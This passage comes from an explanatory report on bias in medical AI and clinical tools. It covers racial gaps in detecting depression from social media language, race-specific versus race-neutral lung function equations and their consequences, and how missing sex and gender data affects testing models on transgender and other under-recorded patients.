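They then trained models to predict the questionnaire score from the posts, using similar amounts of text from each group. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

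| Features and training data | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Words and topics, White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Words and topics, Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Neural language model, White participants | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Neural language model, Black participants | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the model accounts for. The highest share was about 15% for White participants, which is weak for judging individuals, and below 2% for Black participants.

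The correlation stayed at 0.13 when the models were trained on Black people's posts, which suggests that the lack of those posts in training was not the only reason the models had failed. The models trained on Black participants did slightly better on White participants, but with 434 people in each group, that could easily be chance. The difference between 0.39 and 0.13 is much too large to be chance.

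Such failures could also affect public health, because officials have been testing programs that scan social media for rises in depression across a population. In Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*, the computer scientist Munmun De Choudhury warns of "profound public health implications" if these programs miss depression in a large part of the population.

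### Possible explanations

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or that it may show in ways they did not measure, such as tone of voice and speed of speech. On "I" words, they cite research suggesting that White Americans tend to think of themselves as independent individuals, while Black Americans more often combine this view of themselves with another. They did not test this idea.

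The setting may matter too, because Facebook posts have an audience. The researchers cite evidence that depressed people hold back negative emotions in communities that stigmatise mental illness. If the Black participants did this more often, their posts would contain less evidence of depression than a private conversation would.

Another possibility is that the signs of depression in Black participants' posts are fainter or more varied, so a model needs more examples to learn them. Training sets of equal size do not rule this out. Researchers could test it by training on increasing numbers of Black participants and checking whether the results keep improving.

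The model trained on White participants had a correlation of 0.39 with the questionnaire scores of White participants and 0.13 with those of Black participants. The questionnaire itself could cause this gap. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, raise the possibility that tools for assessing depression are less sensitive or valid for some groups. Random errors in the answers would lower any model's correlation with the scores, which is proportional to the square root of the questionnaire's reliability (the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people). For random errors alone to cause the gap, the questionnaire would have to be about nine times less reliable for Black participants, which is hard to believe. It is more plausible that the nine questions consistently leave out some of the ways depression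 affects Black participants, in which case the scores and the posts may reflect partly different experiences.

### Evidence from voices, interviews and chatbots

Later studies have tested related questions more often than they have repeated the original experiment. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive*, a study of young adults' stories about their own lives, still describes the finding about race as "emerging evidence".

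*Predictors of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Multimodal Analysis of Speech* (Khandode, Kosuri and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the idea that voices carry signs that words do not. The researchers analysed telephone interviews with 310 older adults, who also rated their own loneliness. Among White participants, lonelier people used more "I" words and a more negative tone. Among Black participants, no category in the standard word lists was significantly associated with greater loneliness, but louder speech and stronger vowel sounds were. Predictions from the best set of voice features correlated with the loneliness ratings at 0.24 for Black participants and 0.30 for White participants, a much smaller gap than in the Facebook study. However, the study measured loneliness rather than depression, and the researchers describe their comparisons by race as exploratory.

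Their results also suggest that Black people's words carry some information about distress. Black participants who talked more about the past, or used more words such as "she" and "they", tended to be less lonely.

Healio's *AI-based biomarker tool may serve as a promising aid for depression screening* (2025) describes a larger voice study, in which a program learned to detect depression from 10,442 recordings and was tested on 4,456. Its sensitivity was 71.3% overall, 72.4% for Black participants and 80.3% for Hispanic participants. The program therefore did not miss depression more often in Black participants than overall, although the margin of error for them ran from 64% to 80%. A fair comparison would also need each group's specificity and how often each group receives the program's third output, which recommends further evaluation in uncertain cases.

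Language may be a better indicator of depression when someone has asked about a person's feelings. Junias and colleagues used transcripts of interviews designed to help diagnose psychological distress, and labelled participants as depressed or not using a shorter version of the same depression questionnaire. Among participants with depression, a language model they fine-tuned on the transcripts identified 71% of those who were White, 46% of those who were Black and none of those who were Hispanic. But GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model given one example, did best for Black participants, with a balanced accuracy of 0.84 compared with 0.66 for White participants. Only nine Black and three Hispanic participants had depression, so a few people could have changed these results considerably.

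The same study shows that similar error rates across groups can hide poor performance. One training method penalised the fine-tuned model for differences between groups, and its sensitivity rose to between 98% and 100% in all three. But its balanced accuracy was only about 0.57, because it wrongly marked roughly 85% of people without depression as depressed. The study's fairness measure compared only sensitivity, so the model appeared almost perfectly fair.

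Language models' ratings can also vary with the language of the text. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' ratings of social media posts with the same meaning in English and Chinese. GPT-4o was about equally accurate in both, at 45% and 43%, but the models underestimated the severity of depression more often in Chinese.

Private conversations with a chatbot may be a weak basis for depression screening, even though, unlike Facebook posts, they have no audience. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) examined 187,093 conversations from 766 people. Participants with more symptoms used more "I" words, but the best model's AUC was only 0.59, which the researchers consider insufficient for screening. Only 12 Black participants had scores of 10 or more, too few to settle whether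 the markers differ by race.

### Changing the label or adding people

In the knee study, adding Black patients while keeping the radiologists' grade as the label would have done little to explain the racial gap in pain. As a check on their methods, Pierson and colleagues also trained a network to predict the grade, and it reproduced 87% of its variation. Training on more patients might have brought it closer, but even a perfect copy of the grade would explain only 9% of the gap, because that is all the grade itself explains.

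The same problem arose in a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Is That AI Racist?* recounts that the program's developers used medical costs as the label because they assumed that sicker patients cost more. But health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. According to the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Training the program on more Black patients with the same kind of label would not have fixed the problem, because the data would have shown the same pattern of spending.

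Changing the label does not make up for leaving groups of people out of the training data, though. The knee model explained about twice as much of the racial gap when its training data included Black patients. Developers also need enough people from each group to test a model, whatever label it was trained on. The review *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* found that most studies of depression screening from language came from rich countries, mainly the United States, so nobody knows how well many of these models would work elsewhere.

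The Facebook models failed even though they were trained on labels from the patients and equal numbers of Black and white participants. Rai nevertheless told Medical Xpress (*AI analysis of social media language predicts depression severity for white Americans*, 2024) that diverse, representative data are among the most critical improvements needed. The study gives little reason to think more Facebook posts would help, unless the signs of depression are so faint that only a much larger sample would reveal them. Recordings of speech or interviews about mood look more promising, because they would give the model a different kind of information.

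For some conditions, a clinical test provides a better label than the patient's report. People cannot report an early cancer they do not feel, and a biopsy shows far more reliably whether a mole is malignant. For pain, a patient's report is the closest thing to a reference standard, but it does not identify the cause or show which treatment would work. Developers who have both kinds of label can test a model against each. If its errors are equal between groups when measured against the clinicians' label but unequal against the patients' reports, they should find out why the labels disagree before collecting more cases.

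## Lung function: race-specific norms and their consequences

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. Its software compares the results with those expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and for decades it also adjusted for race. This software is far simpler than the neural networks that read X-rays, but both depend on whose data the developers used and whom they counted as healthy.

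### From a breath to a result

The patient takes the deepest possible breath and blows it out as hard as they can until their lungs are empty. The spirometer records the total volume (the forced vital capacity, or FVC) and the volume that came out in the first second (FEV1). If FEV1 is small relative to FVC, something is probably obstructing the airways, as in asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). If both volumes are small but their ratio is normal, the lungs may be unable to expand fully, and the patient often needs more tests.

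The software uses a reference equation to decide what counts as small. Researchers measure many people who don't smoke and have no known lung disease, called the reference population, and fit an equation that predicts volume from age, sex and height. They also calculate a lower limit of normal, which is usually the volume that 95% of comparable people in the reference population exceed. *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Bhakta, Bime and colleagues, 2023), an official statement of the American Thoracic Society, describes this cut-off as arbitrary. A result below it is only unusual for the reference population, whereas treatment trials help doctors decide what counts as high blood pressure.

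The Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international network of researchers, published a widely used set of equations in 2012. It had separate versions for White, African American, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people, and a fifth, "Other", that averaged the four. The Global Lungs Initiative's *Implementing GLI 2012 lung function regression equations* (2015), a guide for manufacturers, gives the formula for the limit:

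lower limit = *M* × (1 − 1.645 × *L* × *S*)^(1/*L*)

*M* is the predicted volume, *S* measures how widely people's volumes vary around it, and *L* corrects for a lopsided distribution. The number 1.645 comes from the bell curve, where 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. Race affects both *M* and *S*. For a Black man, the equation predicts an FEV1 about 15% lower than for a White man of the same age and height.

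Suppose a 40-year-old Black man who is six feet tall has an FEV1 of 3.10 litres. In the equation for African Americans, *M* is 3.84 litres, *S* is 0.138 and *L* is 1.2, which gives a lower limit of 2.95 litres.

| | African American equation | Average ("Other") equation | White equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted FEV1 | 3.84 litres | 4.20 litres | 4.50 litres |
| Lower limit of normal | 2.95 litres | 3.31 litres | 3.56 litres |
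| His FEV1 as a share of the prediction | 81% | 74% | 69% |
| Result | Normal | Abnormal | Abnormal |

His lungs are the same in every column, but his result depends on which equation the laboratory has selected. Spirometer software usually includes several, according to *Strategies for the Management of a Pulmonary Function Laboratory*.

### How lower volumes came to count as normal

In the mid-19th century, Samuel Cartwright, an American physician who defended slavery, built a spirometer and claimed to have found a 20% "deficiency" in Black people. Later researchers also treated the difference as innate. A 1974 study of asbestos workers in Louisiana proposed reducing the expected lung volumes for Black people by 13.2%. But a federal standard for cotton dust proposed a 15% adjustment in 1978 to keep employers from turning away healthy Black applicants because of their lower average lung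 volumes.

These adjustments started from equations based on White people. Researchers later replaced them with measurements from each group. An American survey that produced new equations in 1999 included 2,508 African Americans, 2,639 Mexican Americans and 2,281 White people, so Black people were well represented. The GLI's 2012 collection was much larger, with 74,187 people from 43 countries, but only 4.8% of them were African American (Graham, Marcoux and colleagues, 2025, *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry*).

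The new data described Black people's lungs more accurately, but they also built a lower average into the definition of normal. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* reports a 12% to 15% difference in lung function between Black and White people after accounting for age, sex and height. Researchers had excluded smokers and people with diagnosed lung disease from the reference populations, but not people whose lungs had grown less because of premature birth, childhood infections or air pollution. Bhakta and colleagues point out that people of colour in the United States are more likely to live in areas with polluted air.

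Setting a separate lower limit for each group can hide disease, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a reference population has 1,000 apparently healthy people, but the 100 with the lowest lung volumes have undiagnosed lung damage. If the limit marks the lowest 50 as abnormal, the other 50 people with damage count as normal. In a second group of 1,000, nobody has lung damage, and a separate limit again marks the lowest 50 as abnormal. If researchers assume that everyone in both groups is healthy, specificity appears to be 95% in each, even though the test misses half the people with damage in the first group. This is a form of label bias, because people with lung damage were labeled "healthy". Measuring more people from the first group in the same way would make the limit more precise but would not correct it.

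The difference may also be partly natural. Some researchers attribute it to body proportions, since people of the same height can differ in leg and trunk length. One study found that sitting height explained up to 40% of the variation left after other adjustments, but others found much smaller effects. Estimates of how much of the difference in FEV1 comes from social and economic conditions range from 2% to 43%. If most of the difference is harmless, a single limit will give many healthy Black people an abnormal result. This is the main medical argument for race-specific norms.

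### One equation for everyone

The GLI introduced a race-neutral equation, GLI Global, in 2022. *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* (Bowerman, Bhakta and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, which reweights the existing 2012 measurements so that the four groups contribute equally. GLI Global predicts volumes similar to those of the older "Other" equation, with somewhat wider limits of normal.

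The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations in 2023, with the support of 30 of its 33 workshop participants. The majority argued that race is a poor guide to biology, that race-specific equations had no proven benefit, and that they could hide the effects of harmful living conditions. One of the three dissenters believed that people should be compared with others of the same race because of inherited differences in body proportions. Another worried about losing precision, and the third objected to GLI Global because its developers had used race to weight the data.

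The statement acknowledges that GLI Global does not describe ideal lungs. Its reference population is unchanged, so it still includes people whose surroundings may have harmed their lungs. White patients are now compared with a lower average, which could hide disease in some of them.

Graham and colleagues also found a technical flaw in GLI Global. The developers gave each group a fixed weight for each sex, but the mix of groups varied with age. White people, who have the largest average volumes, counted for more among the oldest adults. As a result, GLI Global predicts a larger FVC for women over 78 and men over 91 than the 2012 equations predict for any of the four groups. Among men aged 90 to 95, all the Northeast Asian data came from one man, whose measurement counted 18.4 times as much as a White man's. Graham and colleagues recommend the older "Other" equation, which also does not require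 the patient's race.

### Who gains and who loses

In 2024, James Diao and colleagues estimated what would happen if the United States switched from the 2012 race-specific equations to GLI Global. They applied both to 17,067 participants in a national health survey and scaled the results up to the 249 million people aged 6 to 79 who could complete a good-quality test. About 12.5 million people would gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing. Medical impairment ratings would change for 8.16 million people, eligibility for firefighting jobs for 2.28 million, COPD grades for 2.05 million and disability payments for 413,000 veterans.

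| Net change with GLI Global | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low volumes with a normal FEV1/FVC ratio | +2.34 million | −5.37 million | −1.37 million | −304,000 |
| Moderate or severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million | −85,000 | No clear change |
| Moderate or severe impairment rating | +638,000 | −938,000 | −38,000 | No clear change |
| Disqualified from firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million | −181,000 | +72,000 |
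| Annual disability payments to veterans | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion | No clear change | No clear change |

The first row shows an increase of 141% among Black people, and their disqualifications from firefighting would nearly double. The firefighting figures count all adults exposed to dust or fumes at work, many of whom will never apply to a fire department. The country has only about a million active firefighters.

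Payments would rise for 216,000 Black veterans. Most of them would receive an extra $1,991 or $4,110 a year, and about 3% an extra $27,600. About 150,000 White veterans would lose $1,991 or $4,110 a year. The man in the worked example would go from 81% to 74% of his predicted FEV1 with the average equation. If he were a veteran with a lung condition from his service, he would fall below the 80% threshold for the lowest disability rating. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the study's payment estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*.

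Diao and colleagues also recalculated the 2020 waiting list for lung transplants, which had 1,399 candidates. On average, Black and Asian candidates would have moved up 21 places and waited about four days less, while White and Hispanic candidates would have moved down about four places and waited one day longer. Some candidates' positions would have changed more. One 72-year-old Black woman would have moved up 150 places and waited 4.6 weeks less. The American system no longer uses spirometry to rank candidates, but doctors still use it when deciding whom to refer for a transplant.

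### Whether the new results are more accurate

Diao and colleagues found that the two sets of equations predicted breathlessness, hospital stays, new lung disease and death about equally well, with AUCs that differed by at most 0.011. For most outcomes, GLI Global increased sensitivity and reduced specificity for Black participants, and did the opposite for White and Hispanic participants. It changed who fell below the threshold but was not much better at distinguishing people who would become ill from those who would not.

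*Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* offers stronger evidence that the Black norms concealed risk. In an American survey, Black people whose FEV1 was normal by Black norms but abnormal by White norms had almost twice the death rate of Black people whose FEV1 was normal by White norms, and a 48% higher rate of breathlessness. However, people with smaller lung volumes tend to fare worse wherever the cutoff is set, so this does not establish where it should be. Bhakta and colleagues also caution that lung disease accounts for little of the difference in death rates between Black and White Americans, so an equation may match death rates better by coincidence.

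*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined how patients' lung function later changed. Among 988 Black patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, 110 had an FEV1 that was normal by the 2012 equations but abnormal by GLI Global. The FEV1 of these 110 patients fell by an average of 2.06% a year, compared with 1.59% among Black patients with normal results by both equations and 1.89% among those with abnormal results by both. We would expect this pattern if GLI Global had detected real disease, but the differences were not statistically significant, and FVC showed no such pattern. *From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026) nevertheless cites the study as a sign that GLI Global correctly identifies disease, which the study cannot establish.

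Outside spirometry, some norms still come only from White populations. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (Russell, Han and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed tests from 7,877 patients at a public hospital in Atlanta, 89% of them Black. With GLI Global, the share of Black patients with an abnormal FEV1 rose from 37% to 52%, while among White patients it fell from 48% to 38%. For total lung capacity, which includes the air left after breathing out, the share of Black patients with an abnormal result rose much more, from 7% to 41%. This was because the hospital's old norms made a 12% allowance for Black patients and the GLI's norms for this test come from White people alone. The old norms for men also dated from 1964 and included many smokers among the "healthy" subjects, so neither 7% nor 41% is a reliable estimate of the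 share of Black patients with small lungs.

### A slow and uneven change

Doctors can check an estimate of kidney function against a more accurate test, but Vyas and Levy point out that no such standard exists for lung function. They see this as one reason hospitals have been slower to adopt race-neutral equations for lungs than for kidneys. *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 66 American lung specialists in early 2024. Just over half said their laboratory used a race-neutral equation, and 64% thought laboratories should. Only 29% of those invited replied. Almost all respondents worked at academic centres, which tend to adopt new guidance sooner, so the national rate of use may well be lower.

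About 30% of laboratories in the Department of Veterans Affairs had switched to race-neutral equations before the department paused the change because it wanted more evidence about the effects on disability payments and lung cancer surgery. In a 2023 study, Bonner and colleagues found that surgeons were less likely to recommend removing a cancer from a Black patient when they saw race-neutral results. Fewer recommendations would deny some patients a chance of a cure but spare others an operation their lungs could not tolerate.

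Many doctors do not know how the choice of equation affects a patient's result. Only about half of the specialists in Brems and colleagues' survey correctly answered two questions about how the equations change the results of Black and White patients. Bhatia-Lin, Bhakta and colleagues (2025) report in *Teaching Internal Medicine Residents to Critically Appraise the Role of Race* that 78% of hospital doctors surveyed before a class on the subject said they did not know how race-specific and race-neutral equations differ.

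### What a mistake costs

Bhakta and colleagues give examples of patients whose results are close to a threshold. Each row in the table describes a different hypothetical patient, and the percentages are shares of the predicted volume.

| Decision | Threshold | African American equation | Average equation | White equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer for a possible lung transplant | Below 40% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
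| Require an exercise test before lung cancer surgery | Below 30% | 31% | 28% | 26% |
| Charge a higher life insurance premium | Below 60% | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| Offer breathing support for muscle weakness | Below 50% | 57% | 53% | 49% |

Replacing the African American equation with the average one gets the first patient a referral, gives the second another test and costs the third money. It makes no difference to the fourth, who would qualify for breathing support only with the White equation.

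An error rate counts every mistake equally, regardless of its consequences. The same false positive could bring a veteran $1,991 a year or keep an applicant from becoming a firefighter. A false negative could let that applicant take the job, at some risk to their health, and deny the veteran compensation. Two groups with equal error rates could therefore fare very differently if more members of one apply for jobs that require a lung test and more members of the other claim disability payments.

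Much of the effect of race-specific norms depends on institutions' rules, though these rules don't change how accurately a spirometer measures a breath. The US Social Security Administration uses a single standard when it assesses disability, while state disability offices have used race-specific equations or adjustments. For seven years, an administrative ruling required race adjustment in workers' compensation claims over asbestos, which made it harder for Black workers to qualify.

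The rules can also make a mistake less harmful. Bhakta and colleagues suggest that employers could hire people with borderline results and give them more protection and monitoring, and that insurers should not apply a strict cut-off without offering another form of assessment. Measuring everyone's lung function between the ages of 20 and 25 would give doctors a personal baseline for later comparison, but would be expensive. In *Author Reply*, a response to a critic of race-neutral equations, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) agree that doctors need to re-evaluate decisions based on thresholds, because every reference equation has limitations.

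Wallbanks raises a further problem in *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic* (2026). If the software no longer requires a patient's race, laboratories may stop recording it, which would make it harder for researchers to check which groups the software's mistakes harm. Laboratories can avoid this by continuing to record race for research without using it in the equation.

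## Transgender patients and other groups missing from the data

Developers can add cases from a group, or compare its error rates with everyone else's, only if they know which patients belong to it. Hospitals nearly always record whether a patient is male or female, but they seldom record whether the patient is transgender (having a gender that differs from the sex assigned at birth). Many record systems also have no way to show that someone is non-binary (not simply a man or a woman) or intersex (born with sexual characteristics that don't fit the usual definitions of male and female).

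### One field for several facts

An "F" in a health record can mean that a doctor assigned the patient female at birth, that her passport lists her as female or that she told the receptionist she is a woman. For most patients with an "F", all three are true. Lau, Antonio and colleagues (2020) note in *An Environmental Scan of Sex and Gender in Electronic Health Records* that people have historically used sex and gender interchangeably, as one attribute with two values.

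Some newer systems have separate fields for legal sex, sex assigned at birth and gender identity, but staff often leave the last two empty. *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1.5 million adult patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Every patient's record included legal sex, but only 20% included gender identity or sex assigned at birth. In Ontario, 0.8% of nearly 400,000 primary care patients had a recorded gender identity.

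Completed fields can also be wrong. *Implementation of Gender Identity and Assigned Sex at Birth Data Collection* describes nine patients at an American hospital whose combinations of entries made no sense. Six turned out not to be transgender. One was a woman whose record listed her husband's first name as her preferred name. She also took a medicine associated with transgender women, so staff may have assumed she was transgender and changed her record.

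These errors affect care because medical software uses sex as a stand-in for hormones, organs and other features that do not always go together. Testosterone treatment raises haemoglobin, for example, so a laboratory that compares a transgender man's result with the female range may wrongly report it as too high. The male range would suit him better, but if he is recorded as male, a reminder system will not invite him for cervical screening, which he may need if he still has a cervix. A person with complete androgen insensitivity, an intersex condition, may be recorded as female on every document but have no cervix. For a non-binary patient, the right haemoglobin range depends on their hormones, which cannot be inferred from the word "non-binary" in their record.

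### A stroke score that asks for sex

MDCalc is a website of medical calculators with millions of users. In *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*, Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that 84 of MDCalc's 821 tools ask for sex or gender, and none of these offers more than two options. Sixteen conflate sex and gender, usually by asking for gender and offering "male" and "female" as answers.

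One of the 84 is the CHA2DS2-VASc score, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors use it to decide who should take anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause bleeding. Patients get one point each for having high blood pressure, being 65 to 74 and being female, among other factors. To allow for women's extra point, European guidelines before 2024 recommended anticoagulants for men with at least 2 points and women with at least 3. For men with 1 point and women with 2, the guidelines only advised doctors to consider the drugs.

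Suppose a 67-year-old transgender woman has high blood pressure and no other risk factors.

| Sex entered in the calculator | Score | Threshold the doctor applies | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 2 | Men's (2) | Recommend anticoagulants |
| Female | 3 | Women's (3) | Recommend anticoagulants |
| Male | 2 | Women's (3) | Only consider them |
| Female | 3 | Men's (2) | Recommend anticoagulants |

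The choice of sex makes no difference if the score and the threshold use the same one. But if the software takes "male" from her legal documents and the doctor applies the threshold for women, she gets weaker advice than other patients with the same risks. The opposite mix-up would not affect her, but it would give a patient with only one of these risk factors a stronger recommendation than the guidelines provide for.

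The 2024 European guidelines removed sex from the score because being female mainly modifies other risks. This also removed the problem for transgender patients, without anyone collecting data about them. But sex can't be dropped from every tool, because some predictions depend on hormones or anatomy. Deb and colleagues suggest that future tools could include direct questions about these if that improves predictions. Adding a third option to the menu would achieve little by itself, because the studies behind most scores have too few gender-diverse patients to show how the score should be calculated for them. The researchers did not test whether confusion over sex and gender had changed anyone's treatment.

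### Software that infers gender

Because the gender fields are mostly empty, some researchers use software to infer who is transgender from diagnosis codes, hormone prescriptions and words in doctors' notes. Gronsbell and colleagues found 20 studies of such programs. In 11, the researchers measured only positive predictive value, which does not show how many transgender patients the program missed. Most studies used a manual review of the records as the reference standard, so a patient who had never told a doctor they were transgender would not count as missed.

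Two studies compared the programs' results with patients' own reports. At Fenway Health, a Boston clinic that specialises in care for sexual and gender minorities, the program found 87% of transgender and gender-diverse patients, and 89% of the people it flagged were correctly identified. Among 1.5 million American veterans, diagnosis codes found only 34% of such patients, and 48% of the people flagged were correctly identified.

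Few patients are transgender, so half of a program's positive results can be wrong even when its specificity is 99.8%. But some of the apparent false positives among the veterans may have been correct, because stigma could have kept transgender veterans from reporting their gender on an official form.

A developer who used such a program to diversify the data would mainly add patients who had sought gender-related treatment and whose doctors had documented it. People who avoid doctors or do not want medical treatment would still be missing.

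### How often studies report results by group

Published tests of medical AI often omit results for different patient groups, even when hospitals routinely record the characteristics that define those groups. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, examined 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age group or race and ethnicity. Only 77 also reported how well the product worked for each of those groups, and eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies and studies funded by manufacturers were not significantly more likely to report results by group. The review did not cover gender identity.

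Regulators' documents have similar gaps. According to RAPS (2025), an association of regulatory professionals, information on sex subgroups was available for 28.7% of the clinical performance studies of AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the products it examined in Japan.

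An overall figure can hide very poor results for a small group. Walston and colleagues calculate the lowest sensitivity a group could have:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of the patients

Across published tests of one chest X-ray product, average sensitivity was 84%, and women made up 47% of patients. If all 16 missed cases in every 100 were in women, the product would have missed 16 of the 47 women with the disease, a sensitivity of 66%. It could have missed every case in a group that supplied 14 of the 100. These figures are worst cases, not estimates, and they assume that a group's share of the people with the disease equals its share of all patients, which often isn't true.

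### Fifteen cases or 150

Reporting results for a small group does not help much if they are too imprecise to interpret. Even a test with hundreds of members of a group may include only a handful who have the disease. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true sensitivities that are reasonably compatible with the result. Walston and colleagues use the Wilson interval:

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

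Here *s* is the measured sensitivity, *n* is the number of people with the disease and *z* is 1.96.

| People with the disease | Cases found | Measured sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 80% | 55% to 93% |
| 150 | 120 | 80% | 73% to 86% |
| 15 | 9 | 60% | 36% to 80% |
| 150 | 90 | 60% | 52% to 67% |

Suppose a model detects 80% of cases in the general population but only nine of 15 among transgender patients. That 20-percentage-point shortfall could still be due to chance. If the model detected 90 of 150, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

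Finding 150 cases in ordinary records could be very difficult. If 0.5% of patients are transgender and 10% of them have the disease, researchers need the records of 300,000 people. If only one record in five includes gender identity, they need 1.5 million.

Even comparisons between men and women often lack enough cases. Walston and colleagues judged that 14 of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis software were probably too small to compare the sexes. They estimate that a test needs about 1,400 people of each sex to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points when 10% of patients have tuberculosis. Trials of autism software have a similar problem with girls, because most children diagnosed with autism are boys.

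### Groups found by an algorithm

Researchers can also look for poorly served groups without knowing anyone's sex, race or gender, an approach called subgroup discovery. In October 2026, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* reported a test of it on a model that detects an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. The researchers combined that model's scores with a separate, general-purpose model's representations of the X-rays, and a clustering program sorted the images into 15 groups of similar cases.

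| Measure | Range across groups by sex, age or race | Range across the 15 discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% to 91% | 61% to 92% |
| Sensitivity | 43% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| AUC | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

Many of the discovered groups shared a feature of the image, such as a side view or a visible medical device. Pacemakers were common in one group with poor results. Another contained a disproportionate number of men with a high body mass index, and the model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts in that group. Some groups had no clear explanation. Two of them looked similar in the records, but the model's sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other.

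The method produces some of these differences, because the program used the model's scores to form the groups and could put images with high scores together. Such a group will have high sensitivity and low specificity, and one had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much more serious the hidden gaps are than the demographic ones. Still, a hospital could use the groups to decide which images a specialist should check. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on the pacemaker group, its balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%.

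Subgroup discovery could reveal a problem for people whose identity nobody recorded, without requiring them to disclose it. But it is unlikely to find a very small group. If 0.5% of the 22,281 test images showed transgender patients, there would be about 111 such images, half as many as in the smallest discovered group. Nothing in particular would lead the program to group them together, either. A different image model produced different groups, so a failure to find a group does not show that the software works well for its members.

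### Changes in the United States since 2025

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which made it federal policy to recognise only two sexes, male and female. Over the following year, about 360 federal data collections lost a question or answer option about sexual orientation or gender identity, according to *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (Bouton and Redfield, 2026). Of these, 338 lost a measure of gender identity, and about 15 lost "intersex" as an answer. Agencies described 83% of the changes as "non-substantive", and only 34 collections went through formal public notice and comment.

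The government also changed its requirements for health record software. Rules due to take effect in January 2026 would have required certified software to be able to record gender identity. In March 2025, the federal health technology office, ONC, announced that it would not enforce this requirement and that software could limit sex to "female" and "male" (ONC, *Enforcement Discretion Notices*, 2025). In June, ONC removed or revised the sex, sexual orientation and gender identity fields in its national data standard. According to AHIMA (2025), an association for health information professionals, a proposed rule called HTI-5 would adopt the revised standard. By October 2026, ONC had issued a final version of the rule, which ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* describes as a way to reduce developers' costs.

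KFF Health News' *Doctors Will No Longer Be Required To Record Patients’ Sexual Orientation* notes that hospitals can still collect the information after these changes. But developers testing a model across many hospitals will have fewer comparable records, and researchers will have fewer national figures to compare them with. The government also removed gender identity from veterans' profile pages, which had supplied some of the self-reported data that showed how many transgender veterans the diagnosis codes missed.

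### The costs of being counted

Some patients have good reason to stay out of the data. In a 2022 survey of transgender Americans that Gronsbell and colleagues cite, 24% said they had avoided medical care for fear of mistreatment, and 24% had not told their providers about their gender. Parents can often see a child's medical record, so an entry about gender may reveal something the child has not told them. Removing names does not fully protect people in small groups, because a few details such as age and place of residence may be enough to identify them.

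Gronsbell and colleagues also warn that programs that infer gender could be used for surveillance while governments criminalise gender-affirming care and seek access to transgender patients' records. Such a program can flag someone who deliberately left the gender field blank. One research team responded by excluding everyone who had chosen not to disclose their sex or gender.

*Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), a survey of critiques of computational fairness, includes data collection without consent and "predatory inclusion" among its main themes. Predatory inclusion means bringing a marginalised group into a system on terms that harm or exploit its members. For example, a company might use transgender patients' records to advertise its product as inclusive, then sell the product to insurers who use it to deny those patients treatment. More data would make the product more accurate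 but no better for those patients.

Bad data can also cause harm. Gronsbell and colleagues describe a study of insurance claims that linked hormone therapy in transgender women to more aggressive prostate cancer. Only 31.5% of the patients coded as transgender women had a record of hormone therapy, compared with 71% in similar data. Critics argued that the diagnosis codes had probably misidentified many of the patients, and that the findings could make it harder for transgender women to get hormones.

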